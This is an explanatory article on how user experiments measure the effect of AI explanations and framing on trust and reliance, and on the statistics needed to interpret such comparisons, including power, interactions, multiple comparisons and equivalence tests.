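# How explanations and framing affect trust in AI decision support, and what comparisons between experimental groups can show

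## What the experiments vary and what they measure

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer to a person who then makes the decision. A bank employee may see a model's prediction that an applicant will repay a loan, or a doctor may see a suggested treatment, and both can overrule it. These systems make mistakes, so users need to be able to tell good advice from bad. Designers have hoped that explanations would help users do this, and the field of explainable AI develops methods for producing them. To test whether explanations help, researchers give the same advice to separate groups of people, present it differently to each group, and compare what the groups think of the system and what they do with its advice.

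Suppose researchers recruit 200 people online and ask each of them to approve or reject ten loan applications. A computer randomly picks 100 of the people to see only the AI's recommendation for each application. The other 100 see the same recommendations with a few reasons beneath each. Afterwards everyone rates their trust in the system from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.4 in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Each version of the screen is called a condition, and the researchers want to know whether the reasons caused the difference of 0.2.

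He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran a real experiment close to this one in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. The AI judged 70% of the cases correctly. One group of 61 saw the AI's advice without explanations. The other four groups, of 61 or 62 each, saw the advice and could consult explanations, either on a dashboard or through one of three chat interfaces.

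### What differs between conditions

In the simplest design, one group sees an explanation and the other does not. An explanation here is anything a system shows to justify its advice, whether or not it reflects how the system produced that advice. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2023) asked people to price six apartments for subletting. A supposed AI then recommended a different price, and two of the three groups also read reasons for it. The recommendation was actually the person's own first estimate, raised or lowered by a random 10 to 20%, so the system did not use any feature of the apartment to produce it. This kind of experiment can measure how people respond to reasons, but not whether they respond differently when the reasons are true.

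Experiments also vary the type of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four types on a loan task. They divided 288 people among six conditions, one for each type of explanation, one with AI advice but no explanation, and one with no AI. One group saw a bar chart in which the length of each bar showed how much a fact about the applicant contributed to the prediction, and its colour showed whether the fact counted towards approval or rejection. Another group saw a counterfactual explanation, which shows what change would alter the result. It consisted of three edited versions of the applicant for whom the model's answer flipped, such as the same person asking for a smaller loan. A third group saw the three most similar cases in the model's training data, with the model's prediction for each. The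 last group saw an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has no credit history, reject", with figures for how reliably the rule predicted the model's output and how many cases it covered.

A rationale gives reasons or reasoning steps in ordinary language, such as "The applicant has repaid two earlier loans and the instalments would take a tenth of her income, so I recommend approval." One of the chat interfaces in the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues produced broadly similar text. It used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to turn the output of other explanation methods into written answers to users' questions.

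Framing conditions change how the system is described or how its advice is worded, but not the substance of the advice. In the imagined loan experiment, the researchers could tell one group that the advice comes from "an AI" and another that it comes from "a statistical formula". They could add a warning ("This system makes mistakes; check its advice"). They could also vary the tone, showing one group "Approve" and the other "Thanks for looking at this one with me! I think we can approve it."

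Stated accuracy is another kind of framing, and He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested it on 281 people in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. One group read only whether the system had chosen to accept or reject the application. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The rest read the same figure with a comparison, for instance that this was about as accurate as the five-day weather forecast. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the advice.

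Some changes in presentation also change the information given. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians received advice as a recommended treatment, as options to consider, or as options to avoid. A list of treatments to avoid contains different information from a single recommendation, so a difference between those groups may reflect the content of the advice as well as its presentation.

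### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is what a person does with its advice. Scharowski and colleagues use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Trust does not guarantee reliance, or the reverse. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so an employee in a hurry may follow a system that she does not trust. Published work often blurs the distinction. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, lists both questionnaire scores and observed agreement as measures of trust. A claim that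 explanations "increase trust" may therefore refer to people's attitudes or to their behaviour.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not necessarily better. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

Suppose the AI is right about seven of ten loan applications. A typical participant agrees with it on seven applications when it gives no reasons and on eight when it does. The increase is an improvement only if the AI was right about the additional application.

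| | Right advice followed (of 7) | Wrong advice followed (of 3) | Total agreement (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| With reasons, extra agreement with right advice | 7 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| With reasons, extra agreement with wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Correct decisions are the sum of right advice followed and wrong advice rejected. Schoeffer and colleagues work out how loose the connection is: with an AI that is right seven times in ten, a person who agrees seven times can end up with anything from four to ten correct decisions. They also derive the accuracy to expect from someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. Let *p* be the accuracy of the AI and *A* the share of its recommendations that the person follows. Following right advice contributes *A* × *p*, and rejecting wrong advice contributes (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*),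 so that

accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If the AI is 70% accurate, participants' accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4*A*, where *A* is the rate at which they agree with the AI. Each increase of ten percentage points in agreement therefore raises accuracy by four points, even if participants' judgement does not improve.

In the 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues, agreement with the AI averaged 74% in the group that saw only its advice and 89% in the group with the basic chat interface. Accuracy averaged 62% and 67%, and the differences in accuracy across the five groups were not statistically significant. By the formula, people who agreed at those rates regardless of whether the advice was right would have scored about 60% and 66%, so extra compliance alone would produce about the same small rise in accuracy. The averages also imply that participants with the chat interface followed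 right advice in about 6.3 of 7 cases and wrong advice in about 2.6 of 3, compared with 5.3 and 2.1 in the advice-only group.

### The common measures

Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale. Scharowski and colleagues used one with twelve statements, including "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Their trust score is the average of these ratings, with the ratings for distrust statements reversed. Other scales run from 1 to 5, which makes raw averages from different experiments hard to compare.

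The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. But agreement also counts cases in which an employee would have approved the loan without the AI's advice to approve it. Many experiments therefore ask for each decision twice, before and after the advice, and measure switching, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it. In the 2025 loan experiment, switching averaged 31% with advice alone and 57 or 58% in the groups with explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and leaves it undefined when the two are the same.

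When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way to the recommendation, so researchers calculate the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves towards the recommendation, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the recommendation. Someone who prices an apartment at $1,000, sees a recommendation of $1,170 and settles on $1,085 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

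Schoeffer and colleagues note two problems with asking participants for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice: people may cling to their first answer, and in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before the advice appears. Final accuracy can be measured without a first answer, and it is the result a bank would care about most, but it combines the effects of the AI's quality, the amount of reliance and the user's own judgement.

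There is no settled way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that set out to measure it, most from 2023 to 2025. Sixteen reported final accuracy, thirteen reported overreliance, eight reported agreement, and eight reported switching. Raees and Papangelis class agreement and switching as measures of reliance but not of appropriate reliance, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right. They treat trust ratings as evidence about perceptions, which may not match behaviour.

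They also find three competing conceptions of appropriate reliance. Ten of the experiments use what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision and yields the definitions given above. Another ten use a stricter conception from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice and one of the two was right. Suppose an employee means to approve a sound application, sees that the AI also advises approval, and approves it. The traditional view counts this as appropriate reliance. The stricter conception leaves it out because the AI changed nothing. The remaining two experiments measure whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse.

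The stricter conception produces two rates: how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to follow right advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. In the 2025 loan experiment, the second rate averaged 57% among people who saw advice alone and between 11% and 29% in the groups with explanations, a much clearer sign of overreliance than the flat accuracy scores. Splitting results by the quality of the advice can also reveal problems that overall accuracy hides. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* found no significant difference between good and poor advice in how closely clinicians who saw options to consider or avoid kept to the plans that the AI mentioned.

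### Assigning people to groups

Random assignment lets chance alone decide who sees which condition, so the groups do not differ systematically in how trusting people are or whether they understand loans. Discarding many participants afterwards weakens this protection. For example, Scharowski and colleagues analysed 380 of the 798 people who finished their survey. Most of the others had failed check questions, but the researchers removed 72 because their weight of advice, the outcome under study, was unrealistic.

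The control group is the baseline. In the imagined experiment, it is the 100 people who see the advice without reasons, because the experiment tests what the reasons add. A comparison with a group that has no AI at all would test whether the advice itself helps. Cau and Spano included both kinds of baseline.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, and the researchers compare different people. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions, and the researchers compare that person's own responses. This removes stable differences between people from the comparison, but one condition can affect how people respond to the next. He and colleagues used both designs in their 2023 work on stated accuracy. After the between-subjects experiment, they ran a second one in which each of 248 people saw all three comparisons that explained the accuracy figure.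 A single experiment can also combine the two designs. Cau and Spano varied the type of explanation between people, but had every participant judge some cases the AI got right and some it got wrong.

Most experiments on explanations and framing compare groups made up of different people, who vary a good deal in how they use a rating scale and how readily they take advice. If the computer in the imagined experiment had split the same 200 people another way and shown all of them the same screen, the two averages would almost certainly still have differed a little. Before anyone can say that reasons raised trust from 3.4 to 3.6, the researchers have to check whether the gap between the two groups is larger than chance would produce.

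## How large a difference a comparison of groups can detect

The gap that chance produces between two groups depends on how much individuals differ and how many people are in each group. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ, is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Suppose trust ratings in the imagined loan experiment have a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale. The average of a group of ten could well be a third of a point too high because a few trusting people landed in it. In a group of 100, the ratings of trusting and wary people would mostly cancel out.

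### From the spread of ratings to a sample size

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For the average of *n* people it is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation, so for 100 people and σ = 1 it is 0.1 points. The difference between two averages is less certain than either average, because both can be off. When the groups are independent their squared standard errors add up, and the standard error of the difference is

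√(σ²/*n* + σ²/*n*) = σ × √(2/*n*).

For two groups of 100 this comes to 0.14 points.

Because trust scales differ from one experiment to the next, researchers often divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation. The result is the standardised difference, *d*. Dividing its standard error by σ as well leaves about √(2/*n*), which depends only on the number of people. (The true figure is slightly higher, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same data, but for small differences this hardly matters.)

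In the imagined experiment *d* is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.14, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the reasons had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 16% of experiments. This percentage is called the p-value. By convention a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%, which requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.28 here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −0.08 to 0.48. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight decrease in trust to an increase of almost half a standard deviation.

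How many people would have been enough? Estimates from repeated experiments scatter around the true difference, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the experiments would fall short of significance. For 80% of them to succeed, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, at 2.8. This probability of success is the study's power, and 80% is the usual target. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors gives the sample size:

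*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| True difference (*d*) | People per group | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 390 | 56% |
| 0.15 | 700 | 54% |
| 0.09 | 1,940 | 53% |

Because *d* is squared, halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample. The two smallest values in the table are realistic for this field. One experiment on AI labels was planned to detect a difference of 0.15, and 0.09 is a pooled estimate from several experiments on presentation.

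The same formula can be rearranged to give the smallest difference that a study would detect with 80% power, which is about 3.96/√*n* standard deviations, where *n* is the number of people per group. For groups of 100 it is about 0.4, close to the 0.389 that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives for the same design. The 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues had 61 or 62 people per group, so a comparison of any two groups could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The figure is 0.57 for Cau and Spano's six conditions, which averaged 48 people, and 0.35 for Scharowski and colleagues' three groups, which averaged 127. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found no power analysis in 111 of 126 quantitative user studies.

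A lower threshold, easily confused with this one, is the critical value, the smallest estimate that could reach significance at a given sample size. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends that researchers report it. For groups of 100, it is 0.28. If the true difference is 0.28 or less, an experiment of that size can still produce a significant result, but no more than about half the time.

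### What a small study finds when it finds something

Suppose an explanation raises trust by *d* = 0.09 and researchers test it with 50 people per group. The standard error is √(2/50) = 0.2, so an estimate is significant only if it is above 0.39 or below −0.39 (1.96 × 0.2). Estimates follow a bell-shaped curve around the true difference of 0.09. An estimate above 0.39 is at least 1.51 standard errors too high, which happens 6.6% of the time. An estimate below −0.39 is at least 2.41 standard errors too low, which happens 0.8% of the time. The power is the sum of the two, about 7%.

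If 1,000 teams ran this experiment, about 926 would find no significant effect, 66 would report that the explanation raises trust, and 8 would report that it lowers trust. About one significant result in nine would therefore have the wrong sign. The 66 teams with the right sign would still greatly overestimate the effect, because an estimate would have to be at least 0.39, more than four times the true effect, to reach significance. The significant estimates would average about 0.48 in size, more than five times the true effect.

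*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes that researchers calculate two kinds of error in statistically significant estimates. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, and a Type M (magnitude) error is one that exaggerates the true effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, and wrong signs practically never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

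Even a study with thousands of participants can give misleading results if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin reexamine a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else. This difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, but earlier research on birth ratios had found differences of around one point or less for most factors. If the true difference were a full point, 19% of significant results from a study of this size would have the wrong sign, and significant results would on average overstate the size of the difference by a factor of about eight.

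They insist that the assumed true effect must come from outside the study. In the worked example, a team that found 0.48 with 50 people per group, and took that figure as the true effect, would calculate that its experiment had 67% power. It might then plan a follow-up with 68 people per group, the number the formula gives for 80% power, but the real power would be about 8%. When the follow-up failed, the team would probably blame the new participants or the new task, although the first result had been mostly luck.

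*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), by Daniël Lakens and colleagues, argues that these two measures help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size, and reporting either the critical effect size or an estimate corrected for selection. With Type S and Type M errors, a sceptic can make almost any finding look unreliable by assuming a tiny true effect. The error rate also depends on which experiments are counted. In the worked example, the chance that a given experiment produces a significant result with the wrong sign is 0.8%. The figure of one in nine applies to someone who sees only the significant results, as readers of published papers often do.

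Lakens and Gelman still disagree about the routine use of Type S and M error calculations in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (Lakens, 2025), a blog post with a reply by Gelman, but neither disputes that selecting significant results inflates estimates. A sceptic can assume a tiny true effect in these calculations, which is a weakness where nobody knows what size to expect. This matters less for explanations and trust, where pooled results give some basis for the assumed size.

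### Why interactions cost more

Researchers often want to know whether an explanation works better in some circumstances than in others. Such a difference between differences is called an interaction. Suppose half of the participants are loan officers and half are members of the public, and half of each group see an explanation. The main effect is the explanation's average effect across all participants. The interaction is its effect on loan officers minus its effect on the public.

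Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out the cost. If the experiment has *N* people in total, the main effect compares two averages of *N*/2 people each, and its standard error is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction combines four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect requires four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, the estimate must be twice as precise again, which requires sixteen times as many people as the main effect.

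What counts as "half as large" is less obvious than it sounds, and a later post by Gelman (2023) gives numbers for it. In each case the average effect is 20:

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

The factor of sixteen assumes that effects vary moderately from group to group. Gelman considers this a reasonable default but agrees that some interactions are larger. Detecting a main effect of *d* = 0.2 takes about 780 people in total. If the assumption holds, the interaction would be 0.1, and detecting it would take about 12,500. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for an interaction half its size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true size.

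A researcher who has found an effect in a two-group study may expect it to vanish in some new circumstance. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, testing this by repeating the study with two extra groups and the same number of people per group lowers power from 80% to 51%. If the new circumstance removes only 70% of the effect, each group has to be four times as large as in the original study, so a study that had 100 people now needs 800.

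For designs with several factors, simulating the experiment is often easier than deriving a formula for power. *How much time to figure out how to get where*, an experiment on planning routes under time pressure, simulated a sample of 300 and found 86% power to detect a main effect of 0.5 and 17% power to detect an interaction of 0.25.

### Appropriate reliance as an interaction

A claim that an explanation makes reliance more appropriate is a claim about an interaction:

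(change in agreement with right advice) − (change in agreement with wrong advice).

In the 2025 loan experiment, the averages imply that the basic chat interface raised agreement with right advice by about 14 percentage points and agreement with wrong advice by about 17, so the interaction between the interface and the correctness of the advice was close to zero.

The effect of an explanation that worked exactly as intended would be easier to detect. If it raised agreement with right advice by 10 points and lowered agreement with wrong advice by 10, the average of the two changes would be zero, but the difference between them, which is the interaction, would be 20 points. The sixteenfold increase in sample size is needed when an explanation mostly makes people more compliant and only slightly more discerning.

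The usual design also makes the interaction easier to detect. Each participant normally judges some cases that the AI gets right and some that it gets wrong, so researchers can subtract one agreement rate from the other for each person and compare these differences between groups. People who readily follow correct advice tend to follow wrong advice too, and the subtraction removes that general readiness. If the two rates are equally variable and have a correlation of *r* across people, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × √((1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)) times that of the main effect. The interaction is therefore twice as uncertain as the main effect when *r* is 0, and equally uncertain when *r* is 0.6.

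High correlations are hard to reach with few cases. When the AI is wrong about three loans out of ten, one mistake changes a participant's rate of following wrong advice by 33 percentage points. Adding cases in which the AI is wrong would reduce this noise, but would also make the AI less accurate than the systems people are likely to use.

Even a significant interaction can be misleading. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments*, a tutorial on power, warns that an interaction smaller than both main effects can arise merely because the measured response does not rise linearly with the mental process behind it. For example, if people already follow 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, anything that makes them more compliant can raise these agreement rates by at most 5 and 40 percentage points, respectively. The data would then show overreliance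 increasing more than good reliance, even if the explanation made people more inclined to comply by the same amount in both cases.

### Several groups and several tests

An experiment with four groups allows six comparisons between pairs (4 × 3 / 2). If the groups do not differ, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one among the six is about 20%. It would be 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap because each group takes part in three. With five groups, as in the 2025 loan experiment, there are ten pairs and the chance is more than 25%. Measuring trust, agreement, switching and accuracy in the same experiment multiplies the number of comparisons that could produce a false positive.

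*Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* lists the standard corrections for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of six comparisons has to reach 0.83%. Tukey's test covers all pairs of groups, and Dunnett's covers only comparisons with a control group, which are often the ones that matter in studies of explanations. Corrections reduce power, so they require larger samples. With six Bonferroni-corrected comparisons, the required sample per group rises from 15.7/*d*² to about 24.2/*d*², where *d* is the standardized difference between groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 then takes about 605 people per group instead of 390.

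Researchers can largely avoid this drawback by preregistering one main comparison. They can also use a multilevel model, which estimates all the group effects together and pulls noisy estimates towards their common average. Gelman writes in his reply to Lakens that the problem of multiple comparisons comes up less often with such models.

Another mistake is to compare the results of two significance tests without testing the difference between them. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) made this problem well known. In its example, one study estimates an effect of 25 and an independent study estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is significant (p = 1.2%) and the second is not, but these results don't show that the treatment worked in one study and failed in the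 other. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

Much larger differences between p-values can also arise by chance. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two runs of the same experiment, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which is unremarkable.

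This mistake is easy to make in research on appropriate reliance. Suppose an explanation significantly increases agreement when the AI is right (p = 0.01), but the increase when it is wrong is not significant (p = 0.2). These results would not show that the explanation helped people rely on the AI selectively. The two increases could easily be the same size, particularly since most experiments include fewer cases of wrong advice and so measure that increase less precisely. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* recommends comparing the effects directly, which here means testing the interaction. Data Colada suspects that inferring an interaction from one significant and one non-significant result is among the main reasons so many underpowered studies of interactions appear to succeed.

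### What a non-significant result can support

A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect, because small studies usually miss small effects. Lakens searched the journal *Social Psychological and Personality Science* for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. In almost all of these, the only basis for the claim of no effect was a non-significant test.

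In the 2025 loan experiment, accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Each participant made only ten decisions. If everyone had a 65% chance of getting each one right, luck alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With that much variation and 61 people per group, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is almost 8 points. It would usually have missed a real improvement of 5 points, which a bank might value highly.

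An experiment can show that any effect is too small to matter, but sampling error prevents it from showing that the effect is exactly zero. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers first choose a smallest effect of interest, such as *d* = 0.2, then run an equivalence test. The common version consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above −0.2 and the other for whether it is below 0.2. If both are significant at 5%, the researchers can conclude that the true difference lies between these bounds. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between them.

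In the imagined loan experiment, the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43. The experiment was too small to show whether reasons affect trust. The interval includes zero, but it also extends well beyond 0.2, so a meaningful effect is still possible.

An effect can be real but too small to matter. In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens imagines researchers who want to show that making some participants carry heavy boxes does not change their mood. The groups' average moods are 4.55 and 4.87, and the researchers consider any difference under half a point unimportant. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which is too wide to show either that the boxes affect mood or that any effect is unimportant. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.50 to −0.14. It excludes zero and just fits within the half-point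 limit, so the boxes do affect mood, but by less than the researchers care about.

Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary tests. For 80% power when the true difference is zero, each group needs about 17.1/Δ² people, where Δ is the smallest effect of interest. That is 70 people per group for bounds of ±0.5, 429 for ±0.2, and 1,713 for ±0.1.

The result depends heavily on the bounds, so researchers should choose them before they see the data. If neither theory nor practical considerations determine the bounds, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study. This is better than setting no bounds, but it bases the bounds on the budget instead of on which effects are important. A team that can afford 100 people per group would test against bounds of about ±0.41. A successful test would rule out large effects of an explanation, but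 not most of the effects that there is reason to expect.

### Many answers from one person

Experiments on AI advice usually collect many decisions from each participant. In the imagined loan experiment, 100 people per group judge ten applications each, for a total of 1,000 decisions per group. Putting *n* = 1,000 into the formulas would be a mistake, because the decisions are not independent. Someone who trusts the AI on the first loan will probably trust it on the ninth, so her later answers add less information than answers from new people would.

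Ten decisions from each of 100 people provide less information than 1,000 decisions from different people, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated. If each person gives *m* answers with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 1,000 decisions are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. An analysis that treated all 1,000 as independent would understate the standard error by almost half. If the explanation had no effect, that analysis would still produce a significant result about 31% of the time, instead of 5%.

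*Ten common statistical mistakes* states that the sample size for a conclusion about groups is the number of people, not the number of observations. The simplest solution is to calculate one score per person, such as the share of ten recommendations they followed, and compare those scores. Researchers can also keep the individual decisions and use a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some people being generally more compliant than others. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, provide code for such analyses and warn that ignoring the dependence between observations can give highly misleading results.

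Extra questions still help somewhat, because a score based on ten loans is less noisy than a score based on one. This lowers the standard deviation between people and makes a given difference easier to detect. The gain soon levels off. With a correlation of 0.3, ten questions per person reduce the variance of the scores to 37% of its value for a single question, and adding more can never reduce it below 30%. The loans are also a sample. If all participants judge the same ten applications, an explanation that happens to suit two of them may look effective however many people take part. Only a test with other applications can show whether it works more widely.

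## Showing how a model works: price predictions and fact-checking

In the 2010s, banks, courts and hospitals began using machine learning models that their staff could not understand. In response, the EU required "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms, as part of its General Data Protection Regulation. Some computer scientists built models simple enough to read, such as scoring systems that a judge could memorise. Others kept complex models and explained individual predictions afterwards, for instance by fitting a simple approximation to the model's behaviour around one case. Both groups seldom checked whether their methods helped users. Rong and colleagues note that only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involve people.

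*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Its four preregistered experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and the first results circulated in 2018.

### Seeing inside a price model

Participants priced apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The version with two inputs worked like this:

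price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A second version kept these figures and added adjustments for six other facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the model's inputs and its prediction. There were four conditions, with the model either transparent or opaque and using either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so the conditions differed almost entirely in presentation. To measure the effect of transparency, the researchers compared the transparent model with the opaque one. A fifth group had no model, which let the researchers measure how much the model itself helped.

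The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with 247 to 256 in each condition. After practicing on ten apartments and learning their real prices, participants judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own price. The researchers measured reliance as the distance in dollars between that price and the model's prediction, so a smaller distance meant more reliance. They chose the sample size to detect a $50,000 difference in this distance, about 4% of the typical predicted price. The formula in the previous section gives 0.25 standard deviations as the smallest detectable difference between two conditions.

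Showing people the model's formula helped them predict its output only when the model was simple. Participants who saw the two-input formula guessed its predictions about 0.9 standard deviations better than the other three groups did. Those who saw the eight-input formula did about 0.6 standard deviations worse than the others.

Participants rated their confidence that the model had got the price right on a five-point scale, which was the closest thing to a trust rating. Their confidence was 0.25 points higher with the transparent two-input model than with the opaque eight-input model (p < 0.001). In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to the US median, the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). The two results are only 1.8 standard errors apart, so the second does not contradict the first.

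Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow the transparent two-input model more closely than the opaque eight-input one. On ordinary apartments, they found no significant difference in any of the three experiments that tested this. These results are stronger evidence that any difference is small than most non-significant results are. Calculated from the reported test statistics, the differences were 0.06, 0.06 and −0.09 standard deviations. Their precision-weighted average is 0.01, with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.10, so an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.2 would rule out a larger difference in either direction.

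However, that comparison changes both whether people see the formula and how many inputs the model has. The paper's appendix separates the two, and the effect of transparency varies with the procedure. People who saw a formula strayed slightly further from the model's predictions in the first two experiments, but stayed slightly closer in the third. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, calculated from the reported tests. Positive numbers mean people who saw the formula ended up closer to the model's prediction.

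| Experiment | People per condition | Smallest detectable difference between two conditions | Effect of transparency, ordinary apartments | Effect of transparency, apartment with a large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 247–256 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.19 |
| 2. Scaled-down prices | 147–152 | 0.32 | −0.15 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 197–202 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 4. Without a warning | 195–202 | 0.28 | not reported | 0.37 |

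In the third experiment, unlike in the others, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their prices, which allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice. Transparency raised this measure by about 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.001). The gap between the first and third experiments on ordinary apartments is 3.1 standard errors, which chance would not easily explain. However, nobody predicted this gap, and the experiments recruited their participants separately, so it merits further study but does not establish why the procedure matters.

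In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those with the transparent two-input model soon gave first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the formula and begun to use it themselves. Measures of how much people revised their estimates would have missed this influence, so in the experiment itself the researchers collected all first estimates before showing any predictions.

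### Catching a large error

To see whether transparency helps people catch errors, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the model valued the apartment at about $1.5 million. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to understand why the price was too high.

In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting this price, with estimates about $37,000 closer to the inflated prediction than those of people with an opaque model (p = 0.003). The effect was larger in the second experiment, where the researchers had predicted it in advance. It disappeared in the third, although an experiment with about 400 people in each group would usually have detected an effect of 0.2.

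Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the formula might distract people from the apartment's odd layout, and that people who understood the model might have correctly predicted its inflated price, then stuck close to it when giving their own. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each apartment and priced it without seeing a formula.

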